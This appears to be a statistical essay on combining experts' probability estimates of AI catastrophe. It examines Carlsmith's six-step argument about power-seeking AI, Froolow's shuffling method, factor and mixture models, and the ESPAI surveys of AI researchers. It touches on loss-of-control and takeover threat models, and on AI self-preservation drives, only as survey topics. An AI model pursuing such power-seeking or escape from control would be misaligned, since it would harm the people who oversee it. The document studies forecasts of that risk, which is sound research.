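| | Multiply first | Pool each step first |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Median | 4.3% | 8.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 4.7% |

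Multiplying first nearly doubles the arithmetic mean, because reviewers who found one step likely tended to find the others likely too. It lowers the other two figures. The lowest product comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave 0.1% to the third step and 0.5% to the fifth. Without his estimates, the own-chain geometric mean of odds would rise from 1.5% to about 5%, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 10.6% to 11.8%.

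Superforecasters who reviewed the argument in 2023 gave the six steps median probabilities of 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but the group's median for the whole argument was 1%. Someone who had only the step medians and multiplied them would underestimate the group's overall median by a factor of five.

### Shuffled estimates

A third method ignores who gave which answer. It comes from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that our galaxy has so many stars that other civilizations seem almost certain, yet we have found no sign of any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the puzzle comes from overconfidence. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets where life begins. Using a single best guess for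 each factor treats all seven as known.

In the paper's toy example, the probability that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy practically impossible. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations because some draws give very large numbers, but the median is only about nine.

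Sandberg and colleagues then took dozens of published estimates and separated them into their factors. They picked a published value at random for each of the seven factors, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Each product is a shuffled estimate, which they call a "synthetic point estimate". The shuffled estimates had a mean of 53 million civilizations and a median of 100, and 30% were below one. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us much.

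Shuffling can also produce combinations that nobody would defend. The published totals ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million civilizations, but about 10% of the shuffled estimates were below one ten-billionth. This may be because researchers assign the same obstacle to different factors. The paper notes disagreement over which requirements belong to "habitable planet" and which to "life begins". If one researcher counts a rare condition under the first factor and another counts it under the second, a shuffle can count it twice.

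Aida and Bjorn's answers can be shuffled in 64 equally likely ways:

| Steps taken from Aida | Number of combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 94% |
| 1 | 6 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.96% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.001% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.0001% |

Only two of the combinations match someone's actual view, and 57 of the 64 give a risk below 1%. The mean is 2.6%, the same as when the analyst averages each step first. The two methods always give the same mean, because picking an estimate for each step independently at random removes the covariance between steps.

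### Froolow's 1.6%

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) applied this method to AI. Froolow, a health economist, surveyed 42 members of online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Froolow adapted the questions from Carlsmith's steps, but dropped the 2070 deadline and assumed that someone had already invented artificial general intelligence. The questions covered only catastrophes from AI that had escaped human control, not deliberate misuse.

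Froolow drew 5,000 shuffled estimates. Just over half were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where this risk is below 3%, and that analysts overestimate it because they ignore their uncertainty about each step. Low estimates are common because a high answer for one step can't make up for a low answer for another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change the product.

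When readers challenged the method, Froolow also calculated the respondents' own-chain estimates and the arithmetic mean for each step. The results can be set side by side:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's answers, then pool | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Shuffle, multiply, then pool | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The essay compares 18.7% with 1.6% and attributes the drop to uncertainty about the steps. But the respondents' own chains give 2.3% without shuffling, so most of the drop comes from multiplying before taking the geometric mean instead of after. The same change lowered the estimate for Aida and Bjorn from 21% to 0.4%. The 5,000 simulations weren't needed for the arithmetic mean, since multiplying the six column averages gives almost the same figure.

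Shuffling itself mainly affected the arithmetic mean, which it cut from 17.3% to 9.6%. The geometric mean moved much less because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts:

log(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₆

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If everyone answers every question, shuffling each question's answers among the experts therefore doesn't change the average logarithm of the products. It can change the average product, which depends on whether high answers to one question tend to be multiplied by high answers to the others.

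This rule is exact for probabilities but only approximate for odds. Probability and odds are nearly equal when a chain's product is small, but differ greatly when the product is close to 100%. For Aida and Bjorn, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.10% with or without shuffling, but shuffling lowers the geometric mean of the odds from 0.4% to 0.10%. Some of Froolow's drop from 2.3% to 1.6% may have the same cause. Missing answers also contribute to that drop, because a respondent who skipped a question has an incomplete chain, but their other answers still enter the shuffle.

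The 1.6% depends heavily on a few extreme answers. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. Froolow had already changed every answer of 0% to 1%, and a smaller replacement value would have made the original figure even lower.

Describing the spread of shuffled estimates as a spread of possible worlds is also a problem, because the spread reflects only the disagreement between respondents. Suppose one respondent thinks that a single unpredictable event will decide humanity's fate, with a 50% chance of catastrophe. Another thinks the problem is either so easy that the risk is 1% or so hard that it is 99%, and finds the two equally likely. Both write 50%, although only the second sees a real chance of a low-risk world. Froolow's survey didn't ask for distributions, and some respondents said that a single number couldn't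 express their view.

The comparison with the Fermi paradox is also limited because the number of civilizations is a count, and uncertainty about a count affects the chance that it is zero, while the result of Carlsmith's chain is already a probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss is 18%, and describing the toss in more detail doesn't reduce it. Froolow was right that the spread matters for planning, since a 3% risk and a 33% risk call for different policies. Which average should guide a bet is a separate question that depends on the payoffs.

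### Knowledge to keep or bias to remove

Whether to shuffle depends on why an expert's answers are correlated. Someone who expects AI abilities to jump suddenly has a reason to think both that safe systems will be hard to build and that humans will fail to contain an unsafe one. Shuffling would pair one of these answers with one from someone who expects slow progress, producing a combination that neither person accepts.

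But the link between an expert's answers could also come from temperament. Suppose two independent steps each have a true probability of 50%, and a cheerful expert gives both steps 10% while a gloomy one gives both 90%. The true probability of both steps happening is 25%, which is what the analyst gets by averaging the answers for each step and then multiplying. Multiplying each expert's own answers first and then averaging gives 41%, which is too high. An expert might also start from a total that feels right and adjust the steps to reach it, and then the link would add no information about the steps.

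If experts disagree because they hold rival theories, it makes sense to multiply each expert's own estimates across the steps and then combine the results. Pooling the estimates for each step before multiplying suits disagreement that comes from noise, though it can't remove a bias that all the experts share.

Froolow said the strongest objection to the essay was that it assumed the steps were independent, but argued that the survey answers weren't correlated enough to change the essay's conclusion. Correlations between steps were somewhat more common than chance would produce, were more often positive than negative, and mostly involved the step about how hard it is to build safe AI. Froolow also noted that few people gave several very low answers. Five respondents gave only one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four.

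Those counts show more clustering than Froolow's reply suggests. If the 19 very low answers, out of about 250, had fallen at random among the 42 respondents, about 0.3 people would be expected to have three or more, but three people did. The pattern is similar among Carlsmith's reviewers, where 13 of the 15 correlations between steps are positive, although formal tests for linked answers need more than a dozen people.

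Several weak correlations can add up over six steps, so their effect on the totals is a better guide than their individual sizes. Froolow estimated that ignoring the correlations might lower the result by about half, and considered this tolerable for a risk that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. That is a fair defence of the general shape of the results, but a weaker defence of the 1.6% headline, because the essay's contest treated a similar proportional fall, from 15% to 7%, as a major change of view.

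Neither the survey nor the reviews can separate the effects of experts' knowledge from those of their temperament. However, the 2023 adversarial collaboration pointed to structural disagreement about AI risk, which gives some reason to multiply each expert's own step estimates together before combining across experts. Keeping each expert's estimates together also lets the analyst mix steps from different experts later.

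### Too many steps and too few routes

Keeping the chains intact doesn't help if each expert's chain is biased. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that long chains tend to give final probabilities that are too low. In his example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each one a 50% chance, which implied a 1 in 64 chance of winning it. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave 74%.

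The later gap suggests that something was wrong with the steps, although a surprising winner doesn't by itself prove that the original forecast was unreasonable. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver judged the later stages using his original picture of Trump, when he should have imagined how he would see Trump after watching him pass the earlier ones. Readers can easily make the same mistake with Carlsmith's chain. The fifth step assumes that AI systems have already caused over a trillion dollars of damage, so a reader has to imagine a world where earlier warnings and safeguards failed to prevent that.

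People may also avoid very high probabilities because they sound overconfident. The wiki article *Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that a 75% market price for Trump's nomination meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't give a six-step chain more than about 26%, or a ten-step chain more than about 11%.

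The same habit raises the estimated risk if the steps describe survival. Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks that many things must go right for humanity to avoid catastrophe. A cautious forecaster who gives each of six such requirements 80% will put the chance of survival at 26% and of catastrophe at 74%. Shuffling would push the estimate the same way, because a single low answer would make survival look unlikely. A reader of Froolow's essay made this objection and considered the resulting high estimate just as biased.

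Carlsmith discusses these problems and, as a check, rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He doesn't think this does much to rule out bias, because he was used to the six-step version and tried to keep his answers consistent. He adds that short arguments have the opposite problem, since they can hide how many things have to happen.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second step, or use one that never looked attractive. Carlsmith therefore calls estimates based on his six steps lower bounds on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes. The gap was much larger for Daniel Kokotajlo, another of his reviewers, whose answers to the six steps multiply to 44% but whose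 overall estimate was 65%.

Froolow's respondents also estimated the whole risk directly, and the essay reports a geometric mean of odds of 23.2% for these answers. It concludes that people answered consistently, because pooling each step first and then multiplying gives a similar figure, 18.7%. However, multiplying each respondent's own steps first and then pooling the results by the same averaging rule gives only 2.3%. Part of this tenfold gap from the direct estimate probably comes from changing answers of 0% to 1%. A direct answer of 0% then counts as 1%, while the product of several low steps can still be far below 1%. The rest of the gap could arise because the multiplied estimates are too low, because the direct answers are too high, or because people were thinking of routes outside the six steps.

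Changing the structure of a chain can also leave the estimated risk almost unchanged or lower it. When Froolow merged some of the steps to leave four, very low totals became rarer, but the geometric mean of odds barely changed. In a later model by Froolow, either catastrophe or a lasting solution to AI safety could arrive first, and the estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Carlsmith's chain has no separate step for a solution that arrives late, so a respondent who expects such a solution has to decide which of the six answers to lower.

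## Statistical models that keep each expert's answers together

If experts hold different views of the world, each expert's answers to separate questions should be related. An analyst can test for this by removing these relationships and checking how much the results change.

### Shuffling the columns

The analyst multiplies each expert's answers into an own-chain estimate, takes the logarithm, and records the variance of the logarithms across experts. The analyst then shuffles the answers separately within each question's column, which reassigns them to experts at random but leaves the column's mean, median and spread unchanged. The analyst repeats the shuffle thousands of times, recalculating the products and the variance of their logarithms each time.

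If experts' answers are unrelated across questions, the real table should look like a typical shuffled one. If 120 of 9,999 shuffles give a variance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 121/10,000, or about 1.2%.

The test works because the variance of a sum has two parts. For a chain of K steps,

Var(log p₁ + … + log p_K) = Σ Var(log pₖ) + 2 Σ Cov(log pⱼ, log pₖ)

where the second sum covers every pair of different steps. Shuffling leaves the variances alone and makes the covariances average zero.

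Aida, for example, gave each of six steps a probability of 10%, and Bjorn gave each 99%. In base-10 logarithms, the variances of the six steps add up to about 1.5, and the covariances between steps add another 7.4. Multiplying each expert's own answers together therefore gives estimates with a standard deviation of 3.0 powers of ten, compared with about 1.2 after shuffling the answers between experts.

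Real correlations between an expert's answers are weaker, but their combined effect grows with the number of steps. If all K steps have the same variance and every pair of steps has correlation r, the variance of the own-chain estimates is 1 + (K − 1)r times that of the shuffled estimates. With six steps, a correlation of only 0.2 doubles the variance.

Positive and negative links can cancel in the total, so the analyst should also look at each pair separately. A single answer of 0.001% can dominate a variance of logarithms, and repeating the test with ranks shows whether it did. If the survey used two question formats, the analyst should shuffle answers only within each format, because otherwise the test may detect the effect of the format instead of the experts' beliefs.

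### An outlook for each expert

The shuffling test can detect a link, but it doesn't describe one. A factor model does, by giving each expert a number for their general outlook:

log-odds of expert i's answer to question k = aₖ + bₖuᵢ + eᵢₖ

Here aₖ is the average answer to question k, uᵢ is expert i's outlook, bₖ is how strongly answers to question k depend on outlook, and eᵢₖ is noise. The analyst scales the outlooks to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

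Suppose a question about catastrophe has an average of 10% (log-odds of −2.2) and a weight of 1.5. An expert with an outlook of +1 will typically answer 33%, and one with an outlook of −1 will answer 2.4%. If a question about AI capability has an average of 90% and a weight of 0.2, the same two experts will answer 92% and 88%. Results from the 2023 adversarial collaboration had a similar pattern, with near-agreement on capability and a wide gap on catastrophe.

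Answers to one question can't separate outlook from noise. With two questions, the covariance equals b₁b₂, which fixes the product of the weights but not each weight. Three questions are enough, because

b₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

where cⱼₖ is the covariance between questions j and k. If the three covariances are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.48, then b₁² is 2.25 and the first weight is 1.5. A fourth question makes it possible to test the model. If a single outlook explains all the links, then c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ should be equal, apart from sampling error. If they clearly differ, the experts may need two outlooks each, perhaps one for how fast AI will progress and another for how hard it will be to control.

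A high outlook score could reflect a theory, a gloomy temperament or a habit of giving large numbers. Including some questions where pessimism calls for a low answer, such as the chance that safeguards will work, helps to identify the habit, because a pessimist will give low answers to them and someone who favours large numbers will give high ones.

### Drawing noisy answers toward the group

An expert's only answer may be a poor guide to what that expert believes. Hierarchical estimation treats each expert as a member of a group and moves unusual answers toward the group's average, by more when the answers are noisy or few. On the log-odds scale,

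estimate = group average + B × (expert's average − group average), with B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ² is the variance of true beliefs across experts, σ² is the noise variance of a single answer, and n is how many comparable answers the expert gave.

Suppose the group average is 5%, one expert says 50%, and τ² and σ² are both 1. With one answer, B is 0.5 and the estimate for that expert is about 19%. If the expert had averaged 50% over four comparable questions, B would be 0.8 and the estimate about 36%. Moving estimates toward the group average usually reduces the average error across experts, although it makes the estimate worse for an expert who really meant 50%.

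The method can also mislead when experts fall into two camps, by pulling both toward a middle position that nobody holds. To avoid this, Albert, Donnet and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation*, allow an extra level, so that each expert's beliefs vary around the average of a school of thought and the schools vary around an overall average. They used two levels for a study of *Listeria* infection in mice, and three for a study of how long PhD students take to submit a thesis. The analyst has to know beforehand who belongs to which school, for instance from the experts' training.

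In an earlier draft, Albert and colleagues (2010) describe asking the same experts for both quantiles and probabilities. The experts gave the shortest and longest times that would cover 95 in 100 students, and estimated how many students in 100 would submit within four years. Each expert answered the two types of question in random order. The model keeps both sets of answers and estimates a separate error for each. ESPAI, the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would have needed this design to show how one person's answers change with the format.

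Albert and colleagues argue that linear and logarithmic pools have difficulty accounting for these separate sources of variation. The benefit they describe is a better explanation of why answers differ, which doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate.

Fitting a separate curve to each expert's estimates isn't enough to gain this benefit. The cybersecurity paper *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) fits a distribution to each of eight experts' estimates of how well a defence works, then combines them in a linear pool that preserves their disagreement. But the model then uses a single conservative figure, the lowest of four pooled means and medians, so it doesn't carry that disagreement into later steps.

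### One camp or two

Analysts can use a mixture model to look for schools of thought that they don't know in advance. The model assumes that each expert belongs to one of several schools, each with its own average answer to every question. The software estimates these averages, the size of each school, and each expert's probability of belonging to each school.

Suppose two equally large camps of experts centre on 1% and 39%, and answers within each have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. An answer of 10% is nearer to 1% in percentage points, but nearer to 39% in log-odds. It is 3.8 times as likely to come from an expert in the 39% camp as from one in the 1% camp, so the expert who gave it has a 79% chance of belonging to the 39% camp. An answer to a second question that favoured the same camp equally strongly would raise that chance to 94%, if the noise in the two answers is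 independent.

Keeping each expert's answers together makes it easier to tell which camp the expert belongs to. If two equally sized camps are only one standard deviation apart on a question, assigning experts to camps by that answer alone will be wrong 31% of the time. With nine such questions and independent noise, the camps are three standard deviations apart, and the error rate falls to 7%.

Correlations alone can't establish that camps exist. If two equal-sized camps differ by dₖ on question k, the covariance between questions j and k is dⱼdₖ/4. A factor model with weights of dₖ/2 and a smooth range of outlooks gives the same covariances. To tell the two models apart, the analyst has to check whether the experts' outlook scores bunch at two ends or fill the middle.

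A fair comparison therefore sets the two-camp model against a factor model, not against a single group with unlinked answers. One common yardstick is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = q ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

where q is the number of adjustable quantities, n is the number of experts, and L is the probability density the fitted model gives to the data. Lower is better. With four questions, the factor model has 12 adjustable quantities (four averages, four weights and four noise levels). The two-camp model has 13 (eight averages, four noise levels and the share of experts in one camp). With 100 experts the extra quantity costs 4.6 points, so two camps must raise ln(L) by more than 2.3 to win.

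Simulation is a safer check. The analyst generates perhaps 1,000 artificial panels from the fitted factor model, with the same rounding and missing answers as the real survey, and fits both the factor model and the two-camp model to each. If the two-camp model often fits better by as much as it did on the real data, the real result is weak evidence for camps. Another good test is to hide some of the real answers and see which model better predicts them from the same person's other answers.

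David Hartley and Simon French proposed a Bayesian method that clusters experts statistically, then calibrates and combines their judgments. In medicine, researchers sometimes group experts by hand. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of clinical trials, mentions a proposal to divide experts into optimists and pessimists when their judgments vary greatly. The review objects that two separate analyses could reach conflicting conclusions. Such a conflict would be awkward for a regulator, but it would also show that the trial hadn't settled the experts' disagreement. A larger problem is that dividing experts by their answers always produces two groups, even if opinion is spread evenly.

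### How round numbers create camps

Rounded answers easily distort mixture models. If 200 respondents write exactly 5%, the model can fit them with a "camp" that has an average of 5% and almost no spread, and the fit improves without limit as the spread shrinks. Setting a minimum spread prevents this, but it is better to treat each rounded answer as a range, so that 5% stands for anything from perhaps 2.5% to 7.5%.

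Answers of 0% cause trouble here too. If the analyst replaces 0% with 0.01%, those respondents are as far from someone who said 1% on the log-odds scale as that person is from someone who said 50%. The analysis may then produce a separate group of extreme sceptics, many of whom only meant "very unlikely". The analyst can instead treat 0% as "below 0.5%", without assuming how far below.

Answers about dates have the same problem. In the 2023 ESPAI data, Grace and colleagues replaced answers such as "never" with 100 million years and found that the choice of number didn't affect their pooled results. In a mixture model of the base-10 logarithm of years, however, those respondents would be at 8, while someone who answered 20 years would be at 1.3. In the 2022 survey, they had used the largest number that any other respondent gave, so the same answer could get a different value in each survey.

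An answer of 50% may mean that the chances are even or that the person has no idea. People who answer 50% to every question can look like a group with a shared view. In a six-step chain, their answers multiply to 1.6%, which makes them look like optimists about AI risk. A model can allow for this by giving each 50% some chance of being a non-answer, but asking respondents what they meant would be more reliable.

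### Bias, information and noise

When outcomes are known, a model can also estimate what makes forecasts wrong. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting performance into three components. Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcome, and noise is variation that doesn't.

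They illustrate these with forecasts of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%. Someone who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails, and all of this variation comes from information. Someone who wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before any toss, and this overestimate is bias.

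Noise arises if a forecaster hears the results of two tosses without realising that only one of them counts. This person says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The forecasts have a variance of 0.1875 but a covariance with the outcome of only 0.0625, and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

The full model assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity Z* is above zero, and that each forecaster forms an imperfect reading Z of it. Then

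bias = E[Z] − E[Z*], information = Cov(Z, Z*), noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

It also assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for both, and their forecasts would look the same as unbiased, noise-free forecasts based on less information.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training in probabilistic reasoning, working in teams and identifying the most talented forecasters each improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was designed to reduce bias.

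*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the same approach to show what pooling achieves. It finds that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and Bayesian aggregation also reduce bias and extract more information. This is the clearest evidence here of a gain over simple pools, but it comes from questions with known answers.

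More recently, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the model to compare versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules as rewards. Versions with similar improvements in Brier score improved in different ways. The one rewarded with the Brier score gained most from better information, while lower noise accounted for comparatively more of the improvement in the one rewarded with log loss.

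The model has two limits for surveys about catastrophe. First, separating bias from noise requires forecasts of many events whose outcomes are known, and Satopää and colleagues say this separation is arguably impossible for a single event. Second, they estimate one level of bias, information and noise for each group, because separate values for every forecaster would be too many to estimate well. If half a group were consistently too optimistic and the other half equally too pessimistic, the estimates could show little bias and a lot of noise. The noise estimate may therefore include structural disagreement.

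A related model from economics does follow individual forecasters. In *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021) split each forecast error into the forecaster's own bias, a shock that surprised everyone, and a remaining individual error. They tested whether the individual errors were equally large for all forecasters. In surveys of US professional forecasters and consumers, they rejected equality at the 1% level for several forecast horizons. Systematic bias accounted for very little of the variance.

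Ignoring such differences makes forecasts look more certain than they are. If two forecasters have typical errors of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but the root-mean-square error of a forecaster chosen at random is √5, or about 2.24. Economists can estimate all this because new growth and inflation figures are published regularly, and researchers could do the same with short-term questions about AI. For the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, they can study only how the answers relate to one another.

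### Field's two outlooks

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for such relations in a survey of 111 AI experts. Most of the 1,090 people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a fellowship programme on AI safety.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Field based the statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. He drew a network of the answers, linking two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. He used this network to describe two outlooks.

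In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who agreed that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent. Those who hold this view typically believe that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

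These links are evidence that certain opinions about AI risk tend to go together. They don't show that experts form two separate camps, because a smooth range of outlooks would produce the same correlations. Field doesn't report a mixture model or any other formal comparison of one-group and two-group models. He also limited the network to the five statements, out of nine, that had the strongest correlations.

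His own percentages suggest considerable overlap between the two outlooks. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Each statement belongs to a different outlook, but if the same people rated both, at least 20% of them agreed with both.

A few people may also have produced much of the pattern. Every average that Field gives for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They disagreed far more strongly than others with the claims that catastrophic risks are overstated (1.57, against 3.27 for academics) and that we can always turn AIs off (1.29, against 2.93). If they made up about 8% of respondents, this difference alone would add roughly 0.13 to the correlation between the two statements, about half of the 0.25 needed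 for a link. Repeating the analysis without them would show how much of the network remains.

Field also asked about technical terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The share was 58% for "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

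People who knew these terms tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23, or about 5% of the variance) with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Experiments would be needed to tell whether learning the terms makes people worry or worried people learn the terms, since the survey can't distinguish the two.

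*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as evidence of two polarised camps, one that assigns AI catastrophe a low probability and one that assigns it a high probability. This goes beyond Field's finding, which was based on agreement ratings rather than probabilities. Someone can agree strongly that researchers should worry about catastrophe while putting its probability at 2%.

### How many people must answer both questions

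Finding such links requires enough people who answered both questions. For a correlation of r, the usual approximation is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, so the study would detect the link four times out of five. For a correlation of 0.3, z is 0.31 and the study needs 85 people; for a correlation of 0.2, it needs 194.

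Noise in the answers increases the number of people needed to detect a correlation. If half of the variance in each answer is noise, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.15, and detecting it takes about 350 people.

Splitting a survey raises the number of respondents needed much faster. If each of two questions goes to an independent random quarter of respondents, only one in 16 sees both, so getting 85 such people takes a survey of 1,360. ESPAI had 2,778 respondents, but Grace explains that most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of them. The allocation at each stage was independent of the others, so the expected overlaps follow from the number of answers to each question. Those numbers come from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

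| Pair of questions in the 2023 ESPAI | Expected number who answered both |
|---|---|
| Long-run impact of AI, and extinction risk (general version) | About 1,290 |
| Date when AI can do every task, and extinction risk (general version) | About 815 |
| Whether AI will cause an intelligence explosion, and extinction from loss of control | About 70 |
| Any two of the 39 tasks, if the survey drew each person's four tasks at random | About 22 |
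| Extinction risk (general version), and extinction from loss of control | 0 |

Enough people answered the first pair of questions to detect a correlation of 0.08. Both questions ask about outcomes as bad as extinction, so their correlation would mostly show how consistently people answer, which is still useful because a model needs nearly repeated questions to estimate noise. The second pair could show whether people who expect AI sooner also think it more dangerous, although the analyst would have to examine the two date formats separately, with about 400 people in each. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can run these tests.

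The 39 tasks, by contrast, form 741 pairs, and each respondent answered four tasks, which covers only six pairs. No assignment of tasks could have given every pair 85 respondents. With eight tasks each, a respondent would cover 28 pairs, and the average number of people answering both tasks in a pair would rise from 22 to 105. Doubling the number of tasks per person therefore gives nearly five times as much information about how the answers are linked.

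A factor model can combine incomplete sets of answers as long as enough people answered each pair of questions, but an own-chain estimate needs the same person's answers to every step. If a survey gave each of six steps to an independent random quarter of respondents, only one person in 4,096 would be asked about all six, so even a survey as large as ESPAI would probably contain no complete chains.

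## What surveys of AI researchers show about catastrophic risk

AI researchers disagree widely about catastrophic risk, but surveys give little evidence that they form separate camps. Most of the published figures are as consistent with a single skewed distribution of opinion as with two opposed groups.

### Four questions about the worst outcomes

The baseline is the 2023 ESPAI survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which is larger than the 2024 round that AI Impacts has since published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Each 2023 respondent received the last question in this table and one of the other three.

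| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, through inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

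At one point Grace and colleagues describe the first three shares as people who gave more than 10%. They must mean at least 10%, because if 51% had answered above 10% on the loss-of-control question, its median would be above 10%, which it is not. The difference matters because so many people answer exactly 10%.

All four means are well above the medians, so the answers are skewed, with many low and a minority very high. The mean on the general question was 16.2%, so the 47% of respondents who said at least 10% must have averaged roughly 28% to 34%.

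The median, the mean and the share of respondents answering 10% or above show that opinion is skewed, but they can't show whether there are separate camps. If 53% of respondents had said 5% and the other 47% had said 29%, the median would be 5% and the mean about 16%. A single bell curve on the log-odds scale, centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 2.4, has the same median and mean. It puts only 38% of people at 10% or above, compared with 47% in the survey, but rounding answers such as 8% up to 10% would close about half of that gap.

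Grace and colleagues don't report how many respondents answered exactly 0%, which anyone averaging the odds would need to know. But on the long-run question, 64% gave a non-zero probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, so at most 36% gave the extremely bad outcome 0%.

Comparing each person's answers to different parts of the long-run question gives the best evidence that respondents don't split cleanly into two camps. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The optimists who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance make up about 33% of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48), which is more than half of the 58% who gave those outcomes at least that chance.

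### Do any known groups explain the spread?

Where researchers work and how senior they are do little to predict their answers. The median probability of extinction was 5% among researchers in universities and also among those in industry. The share who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5% was 58% overall, 56% among people with over 10,000 citations, and 48% among those with 20 or more years in their field. The median for extinction was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe, but so many people answered exactly 5% or 10% that a small shift in opinion can double a median.

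One table in the paper shows a much sharper divide, but it conflicts with other results. It reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Another table gives both groups a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The first table's percentages also don't fit the total for the whole sample. They imply that the two groups contain about 1,000 people with high answers, which would leave fewer than 30 among the other 970 or so respondents if 38% of the whole sample gave 10% or more.

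The figures are consistent if the table has swapped two entries, so that among people who had thought a lot, 41% gave a high probability to extremely bad outcomes and 71% to extremely good ones. The real gap on extremely bad outcomes would then be 41% against 34%. This is an inference, which anyone could check against the public data, but it agrees with the answers to the direct questions about extinction, where the median was 9% for people who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less. Even a real gap would be hard to interpret, as Grace and colleagues note, because worry can lead people to think about a subject.

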